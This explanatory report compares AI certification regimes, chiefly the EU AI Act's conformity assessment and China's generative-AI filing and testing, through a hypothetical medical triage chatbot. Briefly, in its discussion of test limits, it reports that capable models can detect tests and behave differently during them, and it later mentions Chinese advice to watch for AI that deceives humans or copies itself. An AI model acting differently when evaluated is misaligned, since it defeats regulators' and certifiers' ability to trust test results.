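# Would rival regional AI certification regimes help or fragment safety standards?

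## What AI certification is and what rival regimes could change

AI certification means checking an AI model, a product that uses one, or the company behind it against stated requirements. In the strict sense, an outside body does the checking and confirms the result in writing. Governments have long relied on certificates for products such as lifts and heart valves, and several now want them, or something close to them, for AI. The European Union's AI Act requires checks before sale for some uses. China requires providers of many public chatbots to file them with the authorities. Some US states have their own laws. A shared certificate for BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, is only a proposal so far.

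Separate regimes could catch each other's mistakes and fit local needs better than one global rulebook. They could also make companies pay for the same test several times and keep news of a dangerous fault within the country where it was found. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes firms that do not know which standards to follow or which auditors to hire. Google's charitable arm funded that work, and large technology firms have an interest in fewer rulebooks. The complaint still merits attention because small firms have fewer lawyers to work out which rules apply.

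### The chain, link by link

In a hypothetical case, a small Canadian company makes a chatbot that asks people about their symptoms and tells them whether to call an ambulance, see a doctor or stay at home. The chatbot runs on a large language model that the company rents from an American laboratory. The company wants to sell the chatbot in the EU, China and India.

The chain starts with a legal requirement, usually a broad one, such as that a medical product must be safe and do what its maker claims. Engineers can't tell from this what to measure, so a technical standard fills in the detail. In the EU, once the Official Journal cites a standard as a "harmonised standard", anyone who follows it is presumed to comply with the law. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) sketches how a general standard could become a medical one. The general standard would describe the tests,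 and a clinical add-on would set the pass marks for triage, such as a minimum sensitivity (the share of real emergencies that the system flags) and a minimum specificity (the share of harmless cases that it does not flag).

Then somebody runs the test, compares the results with the requirement and issues a statement. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that two global standards bodies maintain for this field, calls a maker's own statement a "declaration" and reserves "certification" for a statement from an independent third party. "Conformity assessment" covers both, and the testing before them. An outside organisation that an EU member state designates to do this work is a "notified body".

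Certifiers usually show that they can be trusted through accreditation, in which an authoritative body confirms that they are competent, impartial and consistent. A foreign government may still want more than that. ISO's *Conformity assessment* explains that under a mutual recognition agreement, countries formally accept the results of each other's testing, inspection, certification or accreditation, which spares exporters from repeating them. A government can also recognize another country's rules as equivalent, meaning that they differ from its own but achieve the same result.

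The last link comes after release, when the certifier repeats its checks from time to time and can suspend or withdraw the certificate. This link is very important for our chatbot because the American laboratory can update the rented model at any moment, so the chatbot that passed in March may not be the one that patients use in June. Armoundas and Singh (2026), in *Total product lifecycle regulatory considerations and recommendations for generative AI-enabled medical devices*, point out that such products may query models that are not themselves medical devices, and that the products' makers may know little about the training data. *Artificial intelligence-enabled healthcare access and user experience* describes a partial remedy that already exists in the United States, where a maker can get a plan for future changes approved in advance, so that changes within the plan need no new application.

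### Three things to certify

People often speak of "certified AI" without saying whether the certifier assessed the model, the system or the company. A buyer learns little about the other two from a certificate for one of them.

Certifying the model would mean testing what the American laboratory supplies, checking what the model knows, how often it makes things up and whether it helps with dangerous requests. Certification of the system would cover the whole chatbot, including its instructions, medical database, screen design and rule for when to hand over to a human. The two tests can give different results. *Emerging shadow health systems* (van Kolfschooten and Petročnik, 2026) compares OpenAI's ordinary ChatGPT with ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in the United States in January 2026. Both run on the same model, but the health version can also draw on a user's medical records, and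 OpenAI tests it against criteria that physicians helped to write. A test of the shared model would miss most of what makes ChatGPT Health risky or useful.

The third object of certification is the company's management process, for which the leading standard is ISO/IEC 42001. An auditor checks that the company has a policy on AI, assesses its risks and acts on what it finds. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that the certificate shows that the process is documented and audited, but not that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. Our Canadian company could legitimately hold the certificate and still sell a chatbot that misses strokes.

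A certificate shows safety only as far as the test behind it measures safety. In *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) distinguish certificates that are false because the product never met the criteria from those that are accurate but miss their purpose because the criteria were wrong. For example, if the standard for triage looked only at English-speaking adults, an honest certifier could pass a chatbot that fails children in Marseille. Independent assessors who gather their own evidence help prevent false certificates, but they don't correct the criteria.

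*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) adds three difficulties specific to AI. Most tests examine a model's answers under controlled conditions, which may differ from what happens to people once a clinic depends on it. Capable models can increasingly detect a test and behave differently during it. A test before release also measures the model only at that time. The paper comes from a body that wants independent certification of outcomes, so it has reason to emphasize the faults of existing methods, but none of the three points depends on accepting its remedy. Cihon and colleagues cite more favorable evidence for certification from studies of ISO 14001, an environmental management standard. Certified firms were more likely to have real environmental practices, and firms with those practices performed better. These are correlations, and they may arise because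 better-run firms are more likely to apply.

### One chatbot, three borders

In the EU, the company first has to find out whether its chatbot counts as a medical device. *Chatbots in medicine*, a study built around an information chatbot at the Geneva University Hospitals, places medical chatbots anywhere from "not a device" to class III, the highest risk class, depending on what they do. Whether a chatbot is a device depends on its intended purpose. According to van Kolfschooten and Petročnik, a maker can use disclaimers and product descriptions to argue that its product has no medical purpose, and so escape the device rules and, as a result, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Armoundas and Singh, however, think a disclaimer is not decisive if the maker promotes the product for diagnosis or treatment, or if the product works that way. For Europe, the first reading looks somewhat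 better supported, because it rests on an EU Court of Justice ruling about what the manufacturer specifically intends.

Suppose the company admits that its product is a triage tool. Armoundas and Singh expect most medical AI software to fall in class IIa or above, where a notified body must take part in the assessment. That requirement also makes the product a high-risk system under the AI Act, and EU lawmakers kept this rule in their May 2026 deal, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing gives 2 August 2028 as the date when the extra duties begin to apply. A notified body has already certified a chatbot called Prof. Valmed, which uses a language model to search validated medical sources, in class IIb. VDE (2025), a German technical association that advised the maker, calls it the first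 AI tool for clinical decision support to be certified in that class. But Prof. Valmed answers doctors, and a chatbot that answers patients directly has no doctor to catch a bad reply.

China would apply two sets of rules to the same product. Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026), a lawyers' guide, places decision-support software in class II or class III of the Chinese device catalogue, and notes that rules on generative AI apply alongside device law. (*Artificial intelligence in Chinese healthcare* puts all medical AI software in class III, but the guide works from the catalogue and is probably the better authority.) The regulator has plenty of experience with AI, having approved more than 110 class III software products based on deep learning by October 2025, according to the newspaper 经济参考报, in *多款产品获市场准入 AI医疗器械商业化提速* (2026). The article lists their uses as triage, detection and support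 for treatment, but the data types it names are all medical images, so a talking triage assistant would have fewer precedents.

Armoundas and Singh list India's Medical Devices Rules of 2017 together with its ethical guidelines for medical AI and a data protection law, both from 2023. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* records that India has also adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard, so a management certificate from Canada would at least refer to a text that Indian auditors know. But no management audit will show whether the chatbot can correctly interpret a farmer's description of chest pain in Bhojpuri.

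### Where the chain splits

The three certification processes can diverge because the governments want different things. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists safety and fundamental rights among the aims of its AI policy, so a European assessor may ask whether the chatbot serves some groups worse than others. China's filing system also covers political content. A chatbot can pass every clinical test and still have no results on political content, and an agreement to accept foreign test results doesn't help if nobody abroad has tested for it.

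Governments can also share a goal but test for it differently. All three want the chatbot to catch emergencies. Suppose it has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%, and one regulator tests it on 1,000 members of the public, of whom 20 have a real emergency. It flags 19 of them and misses one, but it also raises 98 false alarms, so only about one alarm in six is real. Another regulator tests the same chatbot on 1,000 people in a hospital waiting room, of whom 200 have an emergency. It flags 190, misses ten and raises 80 false alarms, so about seven alarms in ten are real. The first regulator may worry about crowded ambulances and the second about the ten missed emergencies, and each may demand an adjustment that makes the other's figures worse.

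This happens at the level of whole systems too. *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence* reports that about 85% of American AI medical devices win clearance through comparison with an older device, and contrasts this with the EU's demand for extensive clinical evidence before sale. Both systems aim to keep patients safe, but they differ on how much to establish before sale and how much to learn from use.

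Even when two regimes share a goal and a test, one government may repeat the test because it does not trust the other's result. Chen (2026), in *China NMPA registration guide*, a consultant's handbook, lists mandatory testing inside the country among the features that set China's device approvals apart. *Artificial intelligence in Chinese healthcare* counts seven AI devices cleared in both the United States and China, where the American approval typically came 8 to 14 months earlier. The review attributes this gap to different regulatory pathways, so it may not reflect distrust, and Chinese reviewers may have spent some of the time on questions that American reviewers never asked. Repeating a test can also produce new evidence. For example, running a Canadian test again in Mandarin, on patients in Chengdu, would do so even if the protocol were identical.

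The remedy depends on whether regulators distrust each other, test differently or have different goals. Accreditation and mutual recognition can resolve distrust. Regulators who test differently need to agree on a method or accept each other's methods as equivalent. If their goals differ, about the best they can do is share a common set of tests and add local ones.

### Why governments want their own regimes

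Digital sovereignty is a state's aim to control the data, computing, software and rules it depends on. The term covers several motives, which together are a large part of why regimes multiply.

Safety is the most straightforward reason for a country to want its own certification. If the Canadian company cannot look inside the American model, an Indian regulator can see even less, and may reasonably want its own tests on Indian patients. Language and culture are nearly as straightforward, since people describe pain, pregnancy or depression in ways that an English-language test set will not contain.

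Industrial policy is hard to separate from safety. A rule that requires testing inside the country protects patients, but it also favours firms with local laboratories. Lobbying can also weaken safety rules. When EU lawmakers amended the AI Act in May 2026, industrial AI won an exemption after sustained pressure from Germany, but medical devices did not, according to MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026). MedTech Europe is a trade body that sought the exemption for medical devices and failed, so its account of why industrial AI won calls for some caution.

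Another motive is security. A health service that relies on a foreign model has to think about who could read its patients' records and what happens if the supplier, or the supplier's government, cuts off access. The last motive is political control. A government may want a say over what a chatbot tells citizens about a past epidemic, or about the government itself.

A single rule can serve all of these motives, though its official title will usually mention only the respectable ones. As a rough check, if the rule binds domestic makers just as tightly as foreign ones, protectionism becomes a less likely explanation, but political control does not. Faveri and colleagues devote a phase of their roadmap for standards bodies to "sovereignty-compatible" designs, which seems to concede that these motives will persist.

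### Four questions for judging rival regimes

Suppose the chatbot is on sale in all three markets, and a hospital in Lyon notices that it has told several women with heart attacks to stay at home. Whether separate regimes help or hurt depends on what happens next.

Independent evaluators are much more useful if they share their methods and results. If French test cases that reveal a fault reach Beijing and Delhi, two more teams can run them within days and may discover that the fault is worse in Hindi. There are decent reasons for some secrecy, though, because a published test can end up in the next model's training data.

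Arrangements for sharing warnings about AI incidents across borders are already weak. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It also listed the exchange of risk information across borders among the most evident gaps. The assessment relied on public information up to August 2026, so it may have missed unpublicized contacts between regulators.

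Accepting foreign certificates saves money and gets useful products to patients sooner, but it also spreads errors. If China and India had simply accepted the European certificate, one assessor's mistake would have let the fault into all three markets. A separate check in India might have caught it.

Competition between certification regimes could weaken or strengthen safety rules. A country may loosen its tests to attract AI companies, and Faveri and colleagues warn of "regulatory venue shopping", in which firms that operate across borders choose the most convenient regime. Standards could also rise if a company decides that building one chatbot to the strictest rules is cheaper than building separate versions for different regimes. Approval speed alone doesn't show which is happening, because a regulator that approves products faster may have dropped a test that protected patients or one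 that never caught anything.

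## How the European Union certifies AI

The EU's procedure for risky AI systems copies the one it has used for decades for toys, lifts and medical devices. The maker shows that the product meets the law, signs a declaration and adds a CE mark. The product can then go on sale in all 27 member states without another assessment, which is what mutual recognition is meant to allow between continents.

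Most of the EU's system relies on self-assessment rather than independent certification. In seven of the eight sensitive areas that the AI Act lists, makers normally check their own systems, and no outsider confirms the result before sale. The duties for high-risk systems also do not apply yet.

### From classification to the CE mark

A company first works out whether its system is high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a product that EU law already requires an outside assessor to check, or a safety component of one. It is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

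The Canadian triage chatbot, already high-risk as a medical device, probably also falls under Annex III, which names systems for triaging emergency patients. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, requires such a system to follow the procedure in medical device law. But it sets different starting dates for medical devices and Annex III systems and has no rule for which date applies to a system in both groups, so a cautious company would plan for the earlier one.

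Makers can claim an exemption from Annex III if their system poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task. They must write down their reasoning before selling the system, show it to national authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but still requires registration.

The maker of a high-risk system has to manage its risks throughout its life, use suitable data for training and testing, keep automatic logs, write instructions and make sure a human can oversee the system. The rules also require an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but they set no numerical threshold. The maker puts the evidence in a technical file. Small and mid-sized companies can use a simplified form, which notified bodies have to accept.

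The file is hard for a company to write if it rents its model from a supplier. The Act therefore requires a written agreement that the supplier will provide the information and technical access the maker needs, and the Omnibus introduced fines for breaching this duty. Our Canadian company would have a stronger claim to this help from the American laboratory than before, although trade secret law still limits what the laboratory must reveal.

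Who checks the system depends on its use. The rules below come from the European Commission's *Article 43* page and, for regulated products, from the Omnibus.

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, if the maker fully applies harmonised standards that cover the requirements | The maker or a notified body, as the maker prefers |
| Biometrics, if such standards are missing or the maker applies only part of them | A notified body |
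| Infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice | The maker |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices, lifts and toys | Whoever the law on that product requires |

If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system, a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

In a self-assessment, the maker checks that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that it designed and monitors the product as documented. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, then continues to monitor the approved quality system. It can also request more tests or run its own and, as a last resort, demand access to the trained model.

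A company that makes a tool for ranking job applicants can put it on the market after doing its own assessment. This is partly for practical reasons, since few outside assessors know AI well and waiting for them would delay harmless products along with harmful ones. But the company has an interest in passing its own tool, and a rejected applicant will rarely find out that the tool was at fault. The Commission can require notified bodies to assess more of the listed uses without a new law, which seems worth doing if inspections find many careless self-assessments.

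After the assessment, the maker signs an EU declaration of conformity, which it must keep for ten years, and adds the CE mark. It also registers most Annex III systems in the EU database. The public can see these entries, except those for systems used in policing and migration.

Then market surveillance begins. The maker has to monitor its system in use and report serious incidents within set deadlines. National authorities can demand the file, test the system, order it off the market and impose fines. As VDE explains, a substantial modification requires a new assessment unless the maker planned and documented the change in advance. An unplanned model update that makes our chatbot miss more strokes would therefore require a new assessment, though someone would have to notice the change first.

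### Late standards

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn words like "appropriate" into criteria an engineer can test. They are voluntary, but a system that meets them is presumed to conform to the requirements they cover, so an authority that disagrees has to show why. A maker that doesn't use the standards has to make its own case that its system conforms.

In May 2023, the Commission asked the two main European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research service. By late October 2026 they had delivered one harmonised standard, and the rest were still in development.

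That standard is EN 18286, on quality management. Its approval, publication and legal effect came months apart. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reported the approval while citation in the Official Journal was still pending, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced publication on 30 July. The presumption of conformity began only with the citation, which Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates to 14 October.

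EN 18286 mainly supports Article 17 of the AI Act, which concerns the provider's quality management, so CEN-CENELEC overstates its effect in writing that the standard "changes everything". A company that follows it has good evidence that it plans its tests and controls its data, but still has no agreed European method for deciding whether its chatbot is accurate enough.

The lack of standards affects makers differently. A face recognition company cannot choose self-assessment until standards cover the requirements, so for now it would need a notified body. Some product laws, such as the one on toys, let makers skip the outside assessor if they follow harmonised standards. Under the Omnibus, a toymaker whose product contains high-risk AI can do this only if it also follows standards covering all the Act's requirements for the AI, or "common specifications", which the Commission can write as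 a fallback. But a recruitment company may assess itself with no standard at all, so missing standards do the most damage in areas like this, where no outside body checks the maker's assessment.

There is also a dispute about who writes these standards. A complainant told the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, that the standards committees' minutes and working documents should be public and that the Commission should make the interests represented on the committees more balanced. In November 2026 the Ombudsman supported the call for openness and asked the Commission for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). CEN-CENELEC notes that ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, worked on EN 18286 from the beginning. Still, deciding what "accurate enough"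 means is a political decision as well as a technical one, and outsiders can't easily challenge reasoning they haven't seen.

### What the Omnibus changed

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for regulated products. The Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Its recitals attribute the delay to the late standards and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities and assessment systems.

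Sources differ on when the EU adopted the law. The European Parliament's research service gives 29 May 2026, which may be a mistake for 29 June. The Official Journal, which is authoritative, records Parliament's position on 16 June, the Council's decision on 29 June and the signing on 8 July. The law was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. According to Parliament's press release, 423 members voted for the law, 57 voted against and 174 abstained.

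The delay has a lasting effect because the Act mostly exempts systems that are already on the market when the duties start. Once a maker has lawfully sold a single unit, the Omnibus lets it keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could stay exempt for years, so for such products the delay comes close to lowering the standard. Makers and users of systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

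I expect the exemption to matter less for chatbots than for, say, software inside a lift, because companies change their chatbots all the time.

 

The Omnibus also tries to ease the shortage of assessors. A notified body that already works under, for example, medical device law may also assess AI requirements if an authority has checked its independence and competence. It must apply for a separate AI designation by 28 January 2028. A recital describes this as a power lasting 18 months, which would end about six months before the duties for medical devices begin. The article only sets a deadline for applying, so it is unclear whether a body still waiting for its designation after the 18 months could keep assessing AI. Designations now come with codes for types of AI. An assessor for our chatbot would need the code for medical devices and probably the one for generative AI.

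The Omnibus exempts machinery from the AI Act's direct requirements, but the Commission must add matching requirements to machinery law that apply by 2 August 2028. For other regulated products, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to identify where existing law already protects people equally well and to limit the AI Act's duties there.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that Brussels only gained time. Raposo thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and the core requirements do survive almost intact. But the machinery change and the new enforcement powers are substantive. Whether the delay was worthwhile depends mainly on whether CEN and CENELEC finish the remaining standards before December 2027, and their record so far is poor.

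### Why not use the international standards?

ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023, well before the EU had anything similar, and adopting it would have saved years. However, Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI, indicated in May 2024 that the standard did not fully match the final Act.

ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 have different purposes. A company that follows ISO/IEC 42001 sets its own objectives for AI and its own criteria for acceptable risk, and can leave out controls if it justifies doing so. A bank, for example, could run an excellent ISO/IEC 42001 system that mostly protects its own interests. EN 18286 is built around the specific duties in Article 17 of the AI Act and the Act's legal objective of protecting the health, safety and fundamental rights of people who may have no connection with the company.

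Control probably matters too, because citation in the Official Journal gives a standard legal force in the EU, and the EU has less say over a text that countries across the world negotiate than over one it requested itself. CEN and CENELEC still adopt some international standards, including ISO/IEC 22989 on AI terminology.

Our Canadian company therefore faces two overlapping systems. Much of the paperwork for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would also help it meet EN 18286, but the certificate gives no presumption of conformity in the EU.

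### General-purpose models

The American laboratory behind the chatbot follows separate rules, which require no notified body or CE mark. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose AI models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Their providers must run tests that include simulated attacks, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

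A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how to meet these duties. Its first signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese laboratory was on the initial list. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show in another way that they meet them.

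The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the Code's Commitment 8, under which a company must decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance. Those people need enough staff, money, information and computing power, and the company has to promote a healthy risk culture. The report concentrates on the division of responsibilities because that measure most needs clarification, so companies could still reasonably disagree about what they had signed more than a year after the Code was published.

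Signing the Code does not give a company a presumption of conformity, which the Act reserves for harmonised standards. The Omnibus states that codes have "limited legal effect" and removes the Commission's power to approve them by a formal implementing act. To demonstrate compliance, a provider may still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. According to the European Parliament's research service, as of October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested standards for these models and was presenting the Code as a comparable tool.

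Enforcement began on 2 August 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). The AI Office can now demand information from model providers, evaluate their models itself, order them to change or withdraw a model, and seek fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are closer to policing than to certification, because a model can go on sale before any official has tested it.

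The Omnibus also put the AI Office in charge of many systems built on these models, if the same company or group makes both, and of AI within very large online platforms and search engines. The Office can inspect premises, order companies to keep data and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. If one of these systems needs an outside assessment before sale, the Commission is responsible for the assessment and delegates the work to a notified body. Regulated products are an exception to the same-company rule, so national authorities would normally still supervise a medical chatbot even if OpenAI made both the chatbot and the model.

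### Cloud and computing sovereignty

The AI Act applies to providers that sell in the EU, wherever they are based, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Our Canadian company would need an authorised representative in the EU, but the high-risk requirements don't oblige it to use a European cloud or a European model. The Act is stricter about foreign assessors, which Article 39 admits only if their country has an agreement with the EU.

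The EU pursues sovereignty mostly through measures other than certification. The European Commission lists two of them alongside the AI Act: the AI Continent Action Plan and the AI Factories. The plan, from April 2025, is a policy programme that places no duties on AI makers. The AI Factories are already operating and give European start-ups and researchers access to public supercomputers.

The Data Act is binding and has applied since September 2025. It makes it easier for customers to switch cloud providers and requires those providers to guard non-personal data held in the EU against unlawful access by foreign governments. The action plan also announced a Cloud and AI Development Act, but the announcement is not binding. A proposed EU certificate for cloud services was still a draft at the end of 2025, five years after the EU's cybersecurity agency published the first version. Member states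 had disagreed over whether its highest level should exclude providers subject to foreign law.

That dispute concerns cloud services, but it could also matter to AI companies. Suppose the EU adopted the stricter version and public hospitals could buy only from clouds at the highest level. Our chatbot could then pass every test in the AI Act, carry a valid CE mark and still lose its hospital customers because an American company runs its servers.

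## How China approves AI services

In China, a company needs the state's approval before it can offer most chatbots to the public. Officials call this "filing" (备案), but government testers test the service twice and can reject it. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, makes the final decision.

The CAC's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), counts 1,245 filed services as of 31 October 2026. Another 955 apps that run on already-filed models had completed a lighter procedure called registration. At the end of 2025, the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC's count leaves out refusals, so it doesn't show how hard it is to pass.

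### Two filings and a label

The binding rule is the Interim Measures on generative AI (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*), which took effect in August 2023. It covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, and exempts organisations that develop or use AI without offering it to the public. Our Canadian triage chatbot talks to patients, so it needs approval under this rule as well as medical device approval. A version that only hospital staff could use would probably be exempt from this rule.

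Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", as 解 and 赵 (2023) explain in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*. In *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南*, a filing guide supported by a Beijing law society, 崔, 范 and colleagues advise companies to assume that this covers any service that informs the public or interacts with it, a broader group than the news apps and social networks the phrase suggests. They also count a public test version as a launch.

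The algorithm filing requirement comes from 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, and 2023 rules extended it to AI-generated text, voices and images, according to 解, 任 and 周 (2026) in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*. The company describes its algorithm in an online system and uploads a self-assessment. It can do this up to ten working days after launch, according to *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a Guangzhou city guide. The filing of the AI service itself, often called "model filing", must come before launch and takes far more work.

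Companies must also label what their AI produces. Under rules in force since September 2025, content that people could mistake for real or human-made needs a notice they can see or hear, and the file's metadata must record that AI generated it. Apps must display the name and filing number of the model they use.

### Who tests and who decides

The company first tests its service, then sends the CAC's provincial office an application form, the security assessment report, the user agreement, the rules for its data annotators, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. 崔 and colleagues suggest allowing about five months to prepare the data, train the model and adjust it. In Beijing, a company has to pass an on-site test before it receives the form.

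The provincial office checks the documents and runs its own tests. Guangdong's office asks for twenty test accounts, ten with the usual filters and ten without, so that testers can see the model's unfiltered output. If the service passes, the file goes to the CAC's head office, which calls in experts, asks the industry and police authorities for their views, and tests the service again. A service that passes gets a filing number. Otherwise, the provider has to file again.

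Registration is for apps that use a filed model without changing it. These apps don't need a security assessment report, and the local office handles the case. But a company that fine-tunes the model, even slightly, must complete the full filing.

This creates a problem for our Canadian company, because its chatbot runs on an American model. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024), from China's standards committee for cybersecurity, told providers to build only on filed foundation models. The standard that followed it has no such clause, but 崔 and colleagues still list building on an unfiled foreign open-source model as a common mistake. The company would probably have to switch to a filed Chinese model. Its European test results would then be for a product with a different model, so an agreement between Brussels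 and Beijing to accept each other's tests would help it very little.

The first foreign companies to get approval were Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo, for their virtual assistants and customer service bots. In July 2026 the CAC approved seven services that run on phones, including Apple's and Samsung's, according to 新浪网's *上线在即？Apple智能完成生成式人工智能服务备案* (2026). Apple had to extend its filing before adding tablets and laptops, which it did in November (界面新闻's *“Apple智能”生成式人工智能服务新增苹果平板、笔记本电脑两类场景，已完成备案* (2026)). A foreign company's service may still run on a Chinese model.

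Companies that skip the filing risk a warning, an order to correct the problem and, if they refuse or the case is serious, suspension. In 2025 Shanghai's regulator opened penalty cases against three websites that had restored AI features it had made them remove. Inspectors in Jiangsu found 50 websites and 42 apps without the required filing or registration and gave them a deadline. Many local governments also pay companies that win approval. Shanghai's Xuhui district, for example, offers up to 5 million yuan per company. Local governments that pay for approvals have a reason to want many of them, so it helps that the head office tests each service again.

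### What the tests measure

The main test for AI services is GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. Its text, State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), keeps the pass marks of TC260-003, a 2024 document from TC260. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the police ministry helped draft the standard, so some of the companies that take the test also helped write it.

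The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The provider has to write at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others.

| Group | Risks | Minimum questions | Overlap with safety tests elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Socialist core values" | 8 | 400 | Partial: terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | Large |
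| Commercial violations | 5 | 100 | Partial: copyright and trade secrets |
| Other people's rights | 7 | 140 | Large: health, privacy and reputation |
| Special uses, such as medical information | 2 | 40 | Large: accuracy and usefulness |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the provider can spread the other 870 as it likes. The provider also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, 500 that it should answer, and 10,000 blocked keywords. It updates the keywords every week and the questions every month.

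For the assessment, someone draws at least 1,000 of the 2,000 questions at random and people judge the answers. Software judges the answers to another random draw of the same size. Both checks look at what the model produces before any filter has touched it. Suppose our chatbot gets these results:

| Check | Questions drawn | Pass mark | Chatbot's result | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks, judged by people | 1,000 | At least 90% | 930, or 93% | Pass |
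| The same, judged by software | 1,000 | At least 90% | 912, or 91.2% | Pass |
| Refuses what it should refuse | 300 | At least 95% | 288, or 96% | Pass |
| Refuses what it should answer | 300 | At most 5% | 18, or 6% | Fail |

A service has to pass every check, and the chatbot refused three more harmless questions than allowed, so it fails. The company could make the model less cautious, but the model might then give more bad answers, and more than 12 additional ones would make it fail the check by software.

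A provider can't use a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample from it is "illegal and unhealthy". After filtering, people check at least 4,000 items, and 96% of those must be clean. Software also checks at least a tenth of the data, and 98% of that must be clean.

### Why 90% does not mean "safe" everywhere

The 90% is an average over very different risks. A set of exactly 2,000 questions could include as few as 60 on endangering someone's health, gross inaccuracy and useless answers combined, and about 30 of those would turn up in a draw of 1,000. A medical chatbot could get all of them wrong and still score about 97%. If it instead failed all the questions on core values, it would score 80% at best and be turned down. The keyword list and the questions to refuse also only have to cover core values and discrimination.

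This is less alarming than it sounds, because China's medical device regulator judges clinical safety separately and a sensible provider would add more medical questions. But a hospital in Lyon couldn't tell from the filing number whether the chatbot recognises a stroke.

The tests that most clearly protect political control cover content that incites subversion of the state, harms the national image or undermines national unity. The list ends with any other content that Chinese law prohibits, so the category can grow without a new standard. A truthful answer about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 would probably fail. Whether an answer counts as "false and harmful information", a more universal-sounding category, depends on who decides what is false.

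A general chatbot can't pass by avoiding politics either, because the questions it should answer must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A specialised model may leave out subjects unrelated to its work, but then it has to refuse questions about them. Our triage chatbot would therefore have to refuse to discuss the Communist Party.

Suppose two chatbots both score 95% on the Chinese test. One gave 50 answers that harmed the national image, and the other gave 50 that revealed patients' private details. A European regulator would worry only about the second. A foreign regulator would need separate results for each risk, and even those might not be enough if its own testers would judge the answers differently.

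### What binds, and what is only advice

The Interim Measures, the algorithm rules, the labelling rules and the technical standard for labels, GB 45438-2025, are binding. GB/T 45654-2025 is only recommended, as the "/T" indicates, and its lists of risks and its test methods are in appendices "for reference". In practice companies can hardly ignore it, because 崔 and colleagues tell them to base their security assessment on it, and the CAC can refuse a service whose assessment is poor.

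China addresses the most extreme AI risks mostly through advice. TC260-003 recommended that providers watch for AI that might deceive humans, copy or modify itself, or help with malware or biological and chemical weapons. It set no test for these risks, and the 2025 standard omits the passage. A model could therefore pass without anyone checking whether it can help make a pathogen, which is among the first things that foreign evaluators of the most capable models want to know.

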